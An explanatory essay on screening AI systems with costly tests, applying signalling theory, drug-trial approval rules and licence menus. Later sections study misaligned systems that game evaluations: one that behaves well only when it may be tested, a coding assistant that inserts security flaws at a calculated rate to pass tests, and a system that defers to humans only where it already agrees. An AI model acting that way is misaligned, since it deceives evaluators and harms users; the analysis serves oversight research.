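# Costly evaluations as a way to screen for trustworthy AI systems

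## What a costly test of an AI developer is meant to reveal

A costly evaluation is a test of an artificial intelligence (AI) system that the system's developer cannot take, or cannot pass, without giving something up, such as money, time or a profitable feature of the product. Regulators, customers and rival companies have reasons to want proof that a system is trustworthy, or aligned, meaning that it pursues what its principals (the people it acts for) want both in tests and in real use. A developer's assurances are weak evidence of this, since the developer of an untrustworthy system can give the same ones without giving anything up. One proposal is to make developers sacrifice something to get approval, in the hope that only those with trustworthy systems will find it worthwhile. The reasoning comes from the economics of information, where it is also used to explain why able workers get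 diplomas and why safe drivers accept insurance policies that leave them with part of the risk.

Brundage's *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment* describes who would gain from proof that AI development is benign. Governments want to protect their citizens, developers want customers to trust them, and competitors want to know that others are taking precautions, so that they need not cut corners to keep up. Brundage explains that such proof is hard to give because the same general-purpose system can serve harmless and harmful ends, and because the information needed may expose trade secrets, private data or security weaknesses. A costly test has some appeal when disclosure carries these risks, because the evaluator learns from the developer's decision to apply as well as from what it discloses.

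### Motives and values

An evaluator who must approve or reject a system cannot see what the developer wants or what the system will pursue once it is in use, and the two can differ. Brundage counts both as part of the problem, since the danger to outsiders may come from an organisation or from a particular system.

A developer with excellent motives may build an untrustworthy system without knowing it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, trace this to the way developers specify goals. In reinforcement learning, a common training method, the developer writes a reward function, which scores each situation and action, and the system learns to behave in ways that score well. The function may match what people value in the situations the developer thought of but not in others. When the AI company OpenAI rewarded a system with points in a boat-racing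 game, the system learned to score highly by circling the targets on the course and never finished the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call such errors "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", and compare them to the gaps that remain in any ordinary contract, even one drafted in good faith.

*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) adds cases with other causes, in which nobody intended the result. A typing error that reversed a sign led GPT-2, an early language model, to maximise inappropriate content. Researchers trained a simulated robotic hand on human feedback, and it learned to look as if it were grasping an object.

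The Volkswagen emissions scandal, which the same paper discusses, is the opposite case. Software in the company's diesel cars detected an emissions test and switched the engine to a cleaner mode until the test was over. The software did what its makers wanted, and the fault was theirs. Confirming only that the software worked as its designers intended would have given an inspector no reason to trust the car.

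A costly test works by influencing whoever bears the cost. A fee charged to a developer can therefore sort developers only by what they know and want. A developer that sincerely but wrongly believes its system is trustworthy will pay as readily as one whose belief is correct. Some economic models leave out the developer. In *Friend or Foe* (2025), for instance, a designer consults an AI agent without knowing whether it wants to help or do harm. The hidden trait belongs to the agent, and a fee that deters a dishonest developer might not influence the agent.

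### Running a test and passing it

A test may be expensive to run because specialists spend weeks attacking the system or because the evaluator has to build a convincing simulation of a workplace. If a public agency pays, the expense does not deter a careless company from taking the test. The agency may still get a more accurate test, with a lower false pass rate, which is the probability that an untrustworthy system passes. If the developer pays instead, the expense becomes an entry cost, which the developer pays whatever the result.

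A test may also be expensive to pass. The passing cost is what the developer must spend, or the system must give up, in order to pass. The developer may have to retrain the system, drop a lucrative feature or delay a release for several months. This cost may have little to do with the cost of running the test. A clerk could check in an afternoon whether a company has published its training data, yet many companies would find that requirement very costly to meet. Conversely, an agency could spend a great deal on a set of questions that any system can pass by answering politely.

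### Signalling and screening

The theory began with a hiring problem in Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973), in which an employer cannot observe how productive an applicant will be but can observe the applicant's education. In his numerical example, one group of workers produces 1 unit of value, the other produces 2, and education makes nobody more productive. An amount y of education costs the less productive group y and the more productive group y/2, where cost includes time and effort as well as money.

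Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with an education level of at least y\* and 1 to everyone else. A less productive worker who gets that education ends up with 2 − y\*, compared with 1 for skipping it, so these workers skip it whenever y\* is above 1. A more productive worker who gets it ends up with 2 − y\*/2, which is more than 1 as long as y\* is below 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore sorts the applicants perfectly, and the employer's belief that educated workers are more productive turns out to be true.

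A costly test of an AI developer is a form of signalling, in which the informed side takes a costly action to show its hidden trait. The test is meant to produce a separating outcome, where different types act differently and so reveal themselves, rather than a pooling outcome, where they act alike and the action reveals nothing. *Signaling Games* (Sobel, 2007) also describes intermediate outcomes, where some types share a signal and others do not. Partial pooling is one example, as when only some of the less productive workers imitate the more productive ones.

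In Spence's example, education can separate the two groups of workers only if it costs them different amounts. If it cost everyone y, all the workers would make the same choice. Economists call the general requirement the single-crossing condition. The costly act must be relatively cheaper for the type that the evaluator wants to identify. In Sobel's version, if a lower type is just willing to send a stronger signal in return for better treatment, a higher type strictly prefers to send it. The name comes from a graph of signals against rewards, on which the curves representing the two types' preferences cross only once.

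Several of Spence's results show that a costlier signal does not necessarily provide more information. Raising the education requirement from 1.1 to 1.9 sorts workers no better and costs each of the more productive workers another 0.4. If the two groups are equal in number, everyone would be better off without signalling, because the employer would pay each worker the average of 1.5, which is more than even the productive workers keep after the cost of education in any separating outcome. A difference in cost between the groups is also not enough to separate them. If workers could acquire only 1 or 3 units of education, 1 would be too little to tell the groups apart and 3 would be more than the productive workers would be willing to acquire.

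The same workers, with the same costs, can also end up pooling. Suppose the employer believes that anyone without the required education is unproductive and that those with it are of average productivity. If the two groups are equal in size, the employer offers 1.5 to the educated and 1 to the rest, and both groups meet the requirement as long as it is below 0.5. Everyone then has the credential, so the employer learns nothing from it. The employer also never sees evidence against these beliefs, because no one applies without the credential. Later theorists proposed refinements that rule out many outcomes of this kind.

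In Spence's model, an employer eventually learns how productive each recruit is, and in equilibrium this experience keeps confirming the employer's beliefs. The evaluator of an AI system may have to wait much longer to discover a mistaken approval. If an untrustworthy system behaves well until the stakes are high, the first evidence of the mistake may be the harm it causes.

In Spence's model the informed side, the workers, acts first, whereas in screening the uninformed side sets the terms so that parties with different hidden traits choose differently. *Signalling* (Kreps and Sobel, 1994) illustrates the difference with a used car whose quality only the seller knows. A seller who offers a long warranty is signalling, since repairs would cost the seller of a bad car more. A buyer who offers the seller a choice of warranties and prices is screening. Similarly, a regulator that announces a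 test and a fee is screening developers, and a developer that volunteers for a test no law requires is signalling.

In the classic screening model, from Rothschild and Stiglitz's *Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets* (1976), customers know how likely they are to have an accident and insurers do not. If insurers offered full cover at a price based on safe customers' risk, risky customers would buy it too and the insurers would lose money. Insurers can instead offer full cover at a high price per unit and partial cover at a low one, limiting the partial cover enough that risky customers prefer full cover. Each customer's choice then reveals their risk. Safe customers bear the whole burden, because they go without the full cover they would like, while risky customers are no better off than if the safe ones did not exist.

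Rothschild and Stiglitz also found that competition among insurers can prevent any stable outcome. If insurers offer separate contracts for risky and safe customers, and few customers are risky, a rival can profit by offering one contract that attracts everybody. That contract cannot last either, because another insurer can lure away the safe customers with slightly less coverage on better terms. Private auditors who compete for developers' business might face the same problem, but a regulator with sole authority over approval does not.

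### A worked example

A regulator cannot tell careful developers, whose systems are trustworthy, from careless ones, whose systems are not. Each developer knows the probability p that its system will pass the test. Entering the test costs c, and approval is worth V to the developer. The expected gain from entering is pV − c, so a developer enters when pV exceeds c. An entry cost that admits only careful developers therefore exists exactly when pV is larger for them than for careless ones. Both types pay the same fee, so the single-crossing condition has to come from this difference in expected benefit.

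Suppose approval is worth 100 to a careful developer and 150 to a careless one, which keeps more of its revenue because it spends less on safeguards. The careful developer's system passes the test with probability 0.9 and the careless developer's with probability 0.2, so their expected returns before the entry cost are 90 and 30. Any entry cost between 30 and 90 therefore makes the test worth entering only for the careful developer. At a cost of 60, the careful developer expects to gain 30 and the careless developer expects to lose 30.

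Suppose there are 100 careful and 100 careless developers. If the entry cost is below 30, all of them apply, 90 careful and 20 careless developers pass, and a pass gives the regulator about 82% confidence that the system is trustworthy (90 out of 110). If the cost is between 30 and 90, only the careful developers apply, so a pass gives certainty. The accuracy of the test therefore raises the regulator's confidence from 50% to about 82%, and the fee adds the last 18 percentage points.

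The fee is more useful when careless developers are common. If they outnumber careful ones by four to one, a pass on a nearly free test gives only about 53% confidence that a developer is careful, while a pass on a test that costs 60 still gives certainty. Similarly, in Spence's labour market model, the proportions of the two groups don't affect the separating outcome. His warning about excessive requirements also applies. The regulator learns as much from a test that costs 31 as from one that costs 89, but a careful developer would much rather pay 31, because it fails one time in ten and loses the fee.

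Suppose the careless developer gets better at gaming the test, raising its result without improving the trait the test is meant to measure. Its probability of passing rises to 0.7 and its expected return to 105, above the careful developer's 90. A rising entry cost now drives out the careful developer first. While both types apply, a pass gives only about 56% confidence that the developer is careful (90 out of 160 passes).

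| Entry cost | Careless developer passes 20% of the time | Careless developer passes 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Below 30 | Both enter; a pass gives about 82% confidence | Both enter; a pass gives about 56% confidence |
| 30 to 90 | Only the careful enter; a pass gives certainty | Both enter; a pass gives about 56% confidence |
| 90 to 105 | Nobody enters | Only the careless enter; every pass is a false pass |
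| Above 105 | Nobody enters | Nobody enters |

With these values, the tipping point is a false pass rate of 60%, where both types expect a return of 90. In general, a fee can screen out only the careless developer if the careful developer's advantage in passing outweighs the careless developer's advantage in profit. Here the careless developer gains 1.5 times as much from approval, so the careful developer must be more than 1.5 times as likely to pass. It is 4.5 times as likely before the gaming, but only about 1.3 times as likely afterward. Changing the fee can't make up for that, because both developers pay the same amount.

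The example assumes that developers know whether their systems are trustworthy. Suppose instead that every applicant is well-meaning and expects a 90% chance of passing, but one in ten is mistaken and has an untrustworthy system with only a 20% chance. A fee of 60 deters none of them. Out of 100 applicants, 81 with trustworthy systems and 2 with untrustworthy ones pass, so the regulator can be about 98% confident that a system that passes is trustworthy. This confidence is high because the test is accurate and such mistakes are rare, and the fee adds nothing to it. The example also assumes a single test with a single result, and repeating the test would change the pass rates.

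### Four views of the proposal

Views differ on whether a real test would behave like the middle or the right-hand column of the table. The most favourable view is that entry costs separate developers, because those who expect to fail an accurate test will not pay to take it. A second view is that the cost must fall on the AI system itself. That cost could come from human intervention, which Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield expect a less aligned system to find more costly, or from tests in which the system does not know whether its task is real, as *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) proposes. Others expect developers with different motives to pass the same tests. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (2026), a general model of signals that people produce with AI help, finds that this outcome becomes more likely if imitation gets cheaper. The most sceptical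 view is that behaviour under test does not reveal values, however costly the test, because two systems can produce identical results in an evaluation and still act differently outside it, as *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) sets out formally.

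## Entry costs that keep out developers who expect to fail

The theory of entry costs comes largely from drug approval, where regulators face a similar problem. A pharmaceutical company usually knows more than the regulator about whether its drug works, and it can profit from selling the drug either way. It must first pay for a clinical trial, which a useless drug will occasionally pass by luck. If the potential profit is large enough, a company will run the trial for a drug it knows is useless. Economists and statisticians have worked out how strict the trial must be for such a company to expect to lose money, and their answer does not depend on how many companies are dishonest.

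### The C/R rule

Tetenov (2014), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information*, has the regulator move first. It announces which trial results will earn approval and commits itself to that rule. The applicant, who already knows whether the product is any good, then decides whether to pay an entry cost of C for a trial. If approval is worth R and the false pass rate is a, a worthless product brings an expected return of aR, so the regulator can keep such products out by making sure that

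a ≤ C/R.

This rule gives the lowest effective fee of 30 in the earlier worked example, where the careless developer had a 20% chance of an approval worth 150.

Suppose a test costs a developer 10 and approval is worth 1,000. To deter developers of worthless systems, the false pass rate must be no higher than 1%, where their expected return of 10 only covers the fee. At 5%, a conventional level in statistics, they expect a return of 50 and will apply. The regulator could deter them again by cutting the false pass rate to 1%, raising the fee to 50, or limiting the value of approval to 200. These changes need not discourage a good developer much. A developer whose system passes 80% of the time expects a return of 800 on a test that costs 10.

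*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a drug trial that costs $10 million and approves 5% of ineffective drugs and 80% of effective ones. If an approved drug earns $100 million, a company with an ineffective drug expects to lose $5 million on the trial and stays out. If an approved drug earns $1 billion, the same company expects to gain $40 million. If companies then tested 20 ineffective drugs for every effective one, 56% of the approved drugs would be ineffective. Only the size of the market differs between the two cases. In the larger market, lowering the approval rate for ineffective drugs to 0.5% would turn the expected gain of $40 million into an expected loss of $5 million.

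The rule does not require an estimate of how many applicants are bad. Tetenov argues that this is an advantage, because good ideas are scarce while anyone can produce thousands of bad ones, and because a regulator never sees the applicants its existing rules have deterred. If applicants ignored incentives, a regulator who wanted to be safe in the worst case would have to reject everything, since any test lets through some bad products. When applicants do respond to incentives, setting the test at C/R is as safe as rejecting everything and still lets good products through. A stricter test adds no safety and rejects more good products.

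According to Tetenov, a regulator who is confident that some applicants are good should use a test slightly more lenient than C/R. A small increase in leniency will attract a few bad applicants, but the extra approvals of good products more than make up for them. As the expected share of bad applicants approaches 100%, the best test approaches C/R.

### The drug-approval calculation

Bates and colleagues applied the rule to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). They assumed that the final stage of trials costs $50 million in total. They chose a figure at the low end of published estimates because a company that knew its drug was useless would run small, cheap trials. They calculated what such a company could expect to earn from testing a placebo under three simplified versions of the agency's rules.

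| Rule for approval | Chance of approving a placebo | Expected gain if approval earns $1 billion | If it earns $10 billion | If it earns $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two trials, both significant | 0.0625% | −$49 million | −$44 million | $13 million |
| One trial at a stricter level | 0.5% | −$45 million | $0 | $450 million |
| Two trials, at least one significant | 4.94% | −$1 million | $444 million | $4.9 billion |

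The usual requirement of two successful trials deters developers who expect to fail, except when the drug would be among the most profitable. The loosest rule barely deters them even for a typical drug. Bates and colleagues note that this rule is looser than the FDA's normal practice, but the agency approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab after one trial with a significant result and one without.

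Tetenov (2016), in *An economic theory of statistical testing*, used the same rule but concluded that a more lenient test would suffice. The ratio of cost to benefit is around 15% for an average trial at this stage, so even a test with three times the conventional 5% false pass rate would deter bluffing. The two results differ because Bates and colleagues looked at unusually cheap trials and unusually profitable drugs. Their approach seems more apt for AI, since frontier systems may be worth billions. If approval were worth $10 billion, a test that costs the developer $1 million would need a false pass rate of at most 1 in 10,000.

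### Letting developers choose their terms

A regulator may not know what approval is worth to each developer. Bates and colleagues address this with licences that cap the developer's profit at an amount that depends on the trial evidence. Before the trial, the developer chooses from a menu of every licence whose average value, for a worthless product, is at most the entry cost C. Dividing such a licence's value by C gives an e-value, a measure of evidence that averages at most 1 when the product is worthless.

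Suppose a trial costs 10 and a developer can choose a test with a false pass rate of 10% and a profit cap of 100, a rate of 1% and a cap of 1,000, or a rate of 0.1% and a cap of 10,000. A worthless product would bring in 10 on average under each option, which only covers the cost of the trial, so a developer who knows its product is worthless gains nothing by entering. A developer who has a good product and expects to earn at most 1,000 from it will pick the 1% test, because a higher cap is of no use to it and a lower one would reduce its profit. Bates and colleagues prove that a developer who wants to maximise expected profit does best with an all-or-nothing test whose false pass rate is C/R, where C is the trial cost and R is the most the developer expects to earn. The regulator therefore gets the right test without knowing R.

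The scheme requires the power to cap profits, which the FDA lacks. Bates and colleagues answer that the caps would rarely limit profits on good products, because the evidence for a product that works grows exponentially with the size of the trial, while the trial's cost may grow only linearly.

A menu of contracts can also reveal how confident a developer is. *Instance-Adaptive Hypothesis Tests with Heterogeneous Agents* (Shi, Wainwright and Bates, 2025) describes a setting where nobody knows for certain whether a product works, but each applicant has a private estimate of the chance that it does not. The regulator offers several contracts, each with its own strictness, fee and reward. Suppose approval is worth 100 to every developer. A lenient test costs 40 and passes 80% of trustworthy systems and 5% of untrustworthy ones. A strict test costs 15 and passes 50% of trustworthy systems and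 1% of untrustworthy ones. The table gives each developer's expected gain.

| Developer's estimate of the chance that its system is untrustworthy | Lenient test | Strict test |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 32.5 | 30.1 |
| 50% | 2.5 | 10.5 |
| 100% | −35 | −14 |

A confident developer pays more for the lenient test, a doubtful one takes the strict test, and one that knows its system is untrustworthy stays away. Each choice reveals the developer's private estimate, so the regulator can use a stricter test where the risk is higher. Shi and colleagues prove that a well-designed menu of contracts lets the regulator achieve the same trade-off between wrong approvals and missed good products as if it knew each developer's estimate. The menu's extra expense over offering everyone a single contract can be as small as the regulator likes. This requires freedom to set the fees and rewards. If the reward is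 fixed, as it may be when the reward is market access, the test limits which beliefs a menu can reveal.

The menu helps only if the developer's confidence has some basis. A developer that sincerely estimates the risk at 10% when it is 50% will choose the lenient test, and so will face an easier test than a less confident developer with the same system.

Ramdas (2026), in *Truthful and Admissible Principal—Agent Testing with Nuisance Parameters*, asks whether a contract can also make developers honest about how large an improvement their technology offers. The developer states an effect size before the experiment, and the reward depends on the claim and the result. Using the likelihood ratio as the reward, which measures how much better the claimed effect explains the result than an effect of zero does, satisfies the C/R logic but encourages exaggeration. If the true effect is 1 and the measurement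 noise has a standard deviation of 1, an honest claim returns 2.7 times the fee on average, while a claim of 3 returns about 20 times.

A worse problem arises if the developer also reports the noise, because it can then profit from a worthless product by understating it. If the true standard deviation is 1.5 and the developer claims an effect of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, a worthless product would return about 1.9 times the fee on average. Ramdas avoids both problems by using a bell-shaped curve around the claimed effect and another around zero to compare how near the result falls to each. The developer's average reward is then highest when it claims the true effect, however noisy the measurement is. On average, every product with a real effect makes a profit, and worthless products still make none.

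### When perfect separation is possible

These results concern a single quality, such as whether a drug works. Regulators of AI may have many requirements. In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) examine which sets of requirements an entry cost can enforce. Their regulator cannot see inside a system, so it judges the system by its evidence distribution, which is how often the system produces each possible test result. A requirement divides these distributions into compliant and non-compliant ones.

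A developer pays a fee C and chooses a licence, which sets the highest price it may charge for its service, depending on the evidence. No licence allows a price above R. Singh and colleagues want the menu of licences to have two properties:

- **Obedience:** a non-compliant developer cannot expect to recover C from any licence.
- **Feasibility:** every compliant developer can expect more than C from at least one licence.

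If both conditions hold, all non-compliant developers stay out and all compliant ones enter, which Singh and colleagues call the "perfect market outcome". A licence that pays either R or nothing is then a statistical test with a false pass rate of at most C/R, so the rule for drug trials is a special case.

In this model, a system's hidden type is its evidence distribution, not its values, so two systems with identical test results count as the same type.

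The central theorem is that a menu with both properties exists exactly when the non-compliant evidence distributions form a credal set, which is a closed, convex set of probability distributions. A set is convex if it contains every random mixture of its members, and closed if it contains its boundary.

Mixing matters because it can let a developer pass a test with models that would each fail it alone. Suppose a regulator requires more than 90% accuracy in both English and French. One model scores 99% in English and 85% in French, and another scores 85% in English and 99% in French. Both fail. But if the developer sends each query to one of the two at random, the service scores 92% in each language and passes.

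No menu of licences can keep out both original models and still admit a mixed service that scores 92% in each language. The average value of a licence to the mixed service is the average of its values to the two models, so if neither model would recover the fee on average, the mixed service would not either. The same holds for a single model that scores 92% in both languages, because it would produce the same evidence as the mixed service.

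Convexity is also enough, because if the non-compliant distributions form a closed, convex set, a flat boundary can separate any compliant distribution from all of them. The regulator can turn that boundary into a licence that pays more on the compliant side, and scale the payments so that the compliant developer makes a profit and no non-compliant developer does.

A checklist usually violates the condition, even when the regulator could enforce each item on its own. A system is non-compliant if it fails any one item, but a mixture of systems that fail different items may pass them all. Requirements on a system's worst-performing group have the same problem.

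Singh and colleagues suggest that a regulator in this position could ban the mixtures too. In the language example, it would have to require an average above 95% across the two languages, because a model with 100% in one language and 90% in the other fails the original rule but averages 95%. This threshold would keep out every non-compliant developer, but also the honest system that scores 92% in both. The regulator could instead replace the checklist with a single weighted average, which satisfies the theorem but allows strength in one area to make up for weakness in another.

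The requirement that the set be closed also means that no entry cost can perfectly separate AI systems that never fail from those that almost never do. A licence that pays enough to attract the developer of a flawless system will also attract the developer of one that fails rarely enough. For example, if the fee is 10 and the licence pays 11 for a success and nothing for a failure, the developer of a system that fails 1% of the time still expects to receive 10.89, which is more than the fee. A regulator can instead set a limit above zero, such as fewer than one failure in 1,000 attempts.

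### The experiments

Singh and colleagues ran three experiments to illustrate these results. One simulated mixing, with three possible test outcomes and three banned distributions. Each banned distribution gave two outcomes a probability of 35% and the third 30%. A developer mixed the three distributions equally, so that every outcome had a probability of one third. When the regulator compared this mixture with each banned distribution separately, it granted a licence because the mixture differed from all of them. When the regulator also tested against every possible mixture of the banned distributions, the developer stayed out.

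Another experiment used Waterbirds, a standard set of bird photographs. In its training data, 95% of the waterbirds appear against water, so a model trained in the ordinary way tends to rely on the background and make mistakes on waterbirds photographed on land. Singh and colleagues treated such a model as non-compliant, and treated one trained to do well on its worst-performing group of images as compliant. The fee was 15 and the licence was capped at 250, which corresponds to a false pass rate of at most 6%. After a setup phase of 300 images, the compliant model's licence grew to the cap, while the non-compliant model's never recovered the fee. The difference came almost entirely from hard images, such as waterbirds on land.

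This setting favoured the regulator, which built the banned set from the ordinary model and a random guesser and so knew in advance what non-compliance would look like. A regulator looking for untrustworthy AI systems may have no example of one.

The last experiment tested fairness without an explicit list of banned distributions. The regulator required the difference between two groups' rates of positive predictions to be below 0.6. Developers bet on their own fairness using pairs of people, one from each group. A developer's licence grew when the predictions for a pair agreed and shrank when they differed, so the developer would gain on average only if the predictions differed for less than 60% of pairs.

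Non-compliant developers could not profit from this licence, but the measure overstates unfairness. At a true gap of 0.5, independent predictions for the two groups would differ 58% of the time, so the licence offers almost no expected gain. Singh and colleagues report that compliant developers took part at a gap of 0.45, and that those with a gap of 0.5 may stay out. They call the latter non-compliant, although 0.5 is below the stated limit of 0.6. By that limit, the licence deterred some developers it should have admitted.

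### What the results assume

Most of these models assume that developers know how good their products are. Bates and colleagues acknowledge that drug companies seldom do. But they argue that companies have a huge supply of abandoned drug candidates, and that a lax test would encourage them to run trials on many of these. The AI equivalent would be a developer submitting a system it already has doubts about.

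Tetenov shows that the C/R rule can still work when applicants are unsure of their product's quality, if the test results follow certain common distributions and the applicant's profit does not rise ever more steeply with quality. He also gives a counterexample in which profit does rise this way. Approval is worth nothing to the applicant if the product is harmful, 1 if it is neutral and 10 if it is good. The trial costs 0.5, so the rule allows a false pass rate of 50%. An applicant who sees a 90% chance of harm and a 10% chance of success still expects to gain 0.34 from the trial, while the regulator expects to lose 0.06. Some AI companies may be like this applicant and accept a high chance of failure for a small chance of a very valuable product.

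Another assumption in the models is that developers maximise expected profit. Risk-averse developers are even less willing to take a losing bet, so deterrence still works, but Bates and colleagues point out that risk aversion may also keep out some good developers. The rule is weaker if approval brings benefits that the regulator overlooks, such as investment or a lead over rivals, because the true R is then higher than the one the regulator used. On the other hand, Bates and colleagues leave out lawsuits and reputational damage, which would make bluffing less attractive.

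Tetenov finds that the test might become almost irrelevant if developers could choose how much to spend on evidence. The regulator could approve anyone who spends as much as approval is worth to the owner of a product with no effect, and only owners of better products would pay that much. This works because better products earn more from approval in his model. It fails if careless developers earn more, as in the earlier worked example.

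This kind of screening also assumes that applicants cannot alter the evidence. In Shi and colleagues' model, applicants can only decide whether to take part. Ramdas assumes an experiment that others can verify, and calls strategic manipulation of data "arguably impossible to handle". Applicants who learn to game the evaluation raise their false pass rate, so a rule based on the old rate no longer deters them.

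Repeated attempts can have the same effect without any dishonesty about the data. If a fee of 10 buys ten independent attempts at a test with a false pass rate of 1%, a worthless system has a 9.6% chance of passing at least once. If approval is worth 1,000, its developer expects about 96 in return for the fee. To remove this expected profit, the regulator would have to cut the false pass rate to about 0.1% per attempt or charge 10 for each attempt. In *A model of multiple hypothesis testing*, Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus similarly find that researchers who test several hypotheses in one study should face stricter significance levels to the extent that the cost of research does not rise with the number of hypotheses. *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (2025) finds that a well-chosen threshold discourages selective reporting only to the extent that data are costly to collect. The threshold therefore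 offers little protection if a developer can cheaply rehearse a test in private.

Finally, the regulator has to know the false pass rate. In a drug trial, patients receive the drug or a placebo at random, so a useless drug can look effective only by chance, and statisticians can calculate how often that will happen. An untrustworthy AI system might pass because it behaves well during the test, not because of chance. To estimate the rate directly, a regulator would need to test many systems that it already knew were untrustworthy. Even if it tested 300 and none passed, it could conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate was below about 1% for systems like those. If the regulator believed the rate was 1% and it was actually 50%, the developer of an untrustworthy system could pay the fee of 10 and expect to collect 500.

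## Tests that cost the AI system something it values

A fee cannot deter a developer that wrongly believes its system is trustworthy, so some researchers have looked for a cost that falls on the system itself. A misaligned system has to give something up to behave well, while an aligned system does not, because good behaviour already serves its goals. The difference in cost that Spence's employers relied on would then come directly from the values that the evaluator wants to know about.

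As Kovařík and colleagues point out, this argument only requires the AI system to behave as if it were reasoning strategically. The system does not need feelings or conscious desires. Here, a system values an outcome if it consistently acts in ways that bring it about.

### Accepting human correction

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggested that a system bears a cost of this kind when a person overrides its choice, because it loses whatever it would have gained from its own action. The loss is small for a system that shares the person's aims, since the person usually wants what the system would have done anyway, and larger for a system with different aims. Willingness to ask for human input might therefore signal alignment, much as education signals productivity in Spence's model. They offered this idea, without a formal model, as a direction for research on far more strategic systems than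 those of 2018.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also warn that a misaligned system could ask for help often, but only where it already agrees with people or has little to lose. Suppose it makes 100 decisions and wants something different from its owner in five of them. It could refer the other 95 to the owner and make those five itself. Its record would look better than that of an aligned system that asked only about the 20 decisions it found difficult. They conclude that counting requests is not enough, and that a workable scheme would have to consider what the requests are about. But an evaluator who already knew which decisions mattered would need the signal much less.

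### A test that might be the real task

An evaluator can prevent this kind of selection by choosing which decision the system faces. In the model of Chen and colleagues, the evaluator gives the system a task in which a misaligned system would prefer a different action from the one the evaluator wants. The evaluator can only decide whether to deploy the system, which means letting it perform the real task, and cannot punish the system or limit what it does.

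The system can take a good action or a bad one. If it is deployed, the payoffs depend on which it takes; otherwise, everyone's payoff is zero.

| Action in the real task | Evaluator | Aligned system | Misaligned system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | G | G | −1 |
| Bad | −1 | −1 | R |

Both G and R are positive. R measures how much a misaligned system gains from the bad action, compared with what it loses by taking the good one. Actions in a test bring no payoff. For example, a misaligned coding assistant might gain from putting a security flaw into a bank's software but not into a simulated program.

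A misaligned system that could recognise the tests would behave well in them and badly afterward, and the evaluator would learn nothing. The evaluator therefore makes the tests look the same as the real task. It first announces the number of tests, N, and the rule for using their results. It then runs the system on N simulated versions of the task, either resetting the system's memory each time or using N identical copies. If the results satisfy the rule, it gives the system the real task.

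The system knows the rules and the number of tests, but not how many tasks it has already done or whether the present one is real. Game theorists call this imperfect recall. Software can work this way if its memory is erased. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) gives the example of a medical system that protects privacy by deleting what it has learned about unsuitable blood donors.

Without memory, a misaligned system cannot follow a plan such as behaving well five times and badly the sixth. It can only choose one probability, p, of behaving well that applies to every task.

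### How often a misaligned system passes

Suppose the evaluator deploys only systems that behave well in all N tests. An aligned system always behaves well, so it passes. A misaligned system that always behaved badly would fail the first test and get nothing, while one that always behaved well would pass and then lose 1 on the real task. It can do better than either by mixing the two. It passes all the tests with probability pᴺ, and on the real task it gains R with probability 1 − p and loses 1 with probability p. Its expected payoff is therefore

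pᴺ [R − (R + 1)p].

A higher p makes deployment more likely but less valuable. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best compromise:

p = NR / ((N + 1)(R + 1)).

This matches the strategy in Chen and colleagues' second proposition. If R is 1, so that the bad action gains the system as much as the good action costs it, the formula gives these results:

| Number of tests | Chance of good behaviour on each task | Chance of deployment | Chance of deployment followed by the bad action |
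|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% | 19% |
| 2 | 33% | 11% | 7% |
| 5 | 42% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| 10 | 45% | 0.04% | 0.02% |

More tests make a misaligned system behave better, because any given task is more likely to be a test. But more tests also give the evaluator more chances to see the system behave badly. Chen and colleagues prove that the second effect is always larger, so each extra test lowers the system's chance of being deployed. They also show that p never rises above R/(R + 1), because above that value the system would expect to lose from deployment.

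The number of tests needed depends heavily on R. With five tests, a misaligned system has a 1.3% chance of being deployed if R is 1 and a 24% chance if R is 9. Extra tests hardly help in the limiting case, where good behaviour on the real task is no worse for the system than rejection. Kovařík and colleagues give the example of a coding assistant that faces 1,000 tests and then 10,000 real tasks. It does best by inserting a flaw in about one of every 1,000 tasks. This gives it a 37% chance of passing every test, and if it passes, it inserts about ten flaws in real software. With a single test, its chance of passing would be 50%, only 13 percentage points higher.

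Chen and colleagues call their test a "costly screening device" because a misaligned system has to forgo a bad action to pass it. In their account, the more misaligned a system is, the more it gives up by behaving well. This is the single-crossing condition, and it clearly holds between aligned and misaligned systems. Among misaligned systems, however, the test most easily catches those with the least interest in the bad action. Systems with a higher R have more to gain from deployment, so they put up with more good behaviour to get it and pass more often.

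### Ordeals

Economists have studied similar devices in aid programmes and health care. An ordeal is a burden other than a payment, such as a long wait or a tedious form, that people must bear to qualify for a benefit. The term comes from Nichols and Zeckhauser (1982), in *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients*. If a benefit is worth 100 units of welfare to one applicant and 10 to another, an ordeal that reduces welfare by 11 units will deter only the second. Eyal and Herlitz (2020), in *Symposium*, explain that an ordeal has an advantage over a fee because a fee deters poor people more than rich ones, while losing an hour may be equally unwelcome to both.

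In this example everyone bears the same burden, so the ordeal sorts people by how much they want the benefit. That would not work against a misaligned system, which may gain more from deployment than an aligned one. Nichols and Zeckhauser explain that ordeals sort better if they burden the intended recipients less. For example, an insurer that pays for treatment only in hospital may deter people with minor complaints, while most seriously ill patients would prefer to be there anyway. The AI test is similar, since an aligned system would choose to behave well anyway.

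Ordeals seldom separate people as clearly as this test separates AI systems. *Ordeal Mechanisms In Targeting*, a study of a cash-transfer programme in Indonesia, notes that time spent applying for aid costs a rich person more money but may cause a poor person more hardship. *Comparison of Screening Devices* (Yang, Dworczak and Akbarpour, 2024) judges such devices by how well they direct benefits to the intended people and by how much those people still gain after the burden of the ordeal is subtracted. The AI test does well on the second criterion, because an aligned system loses nothing.

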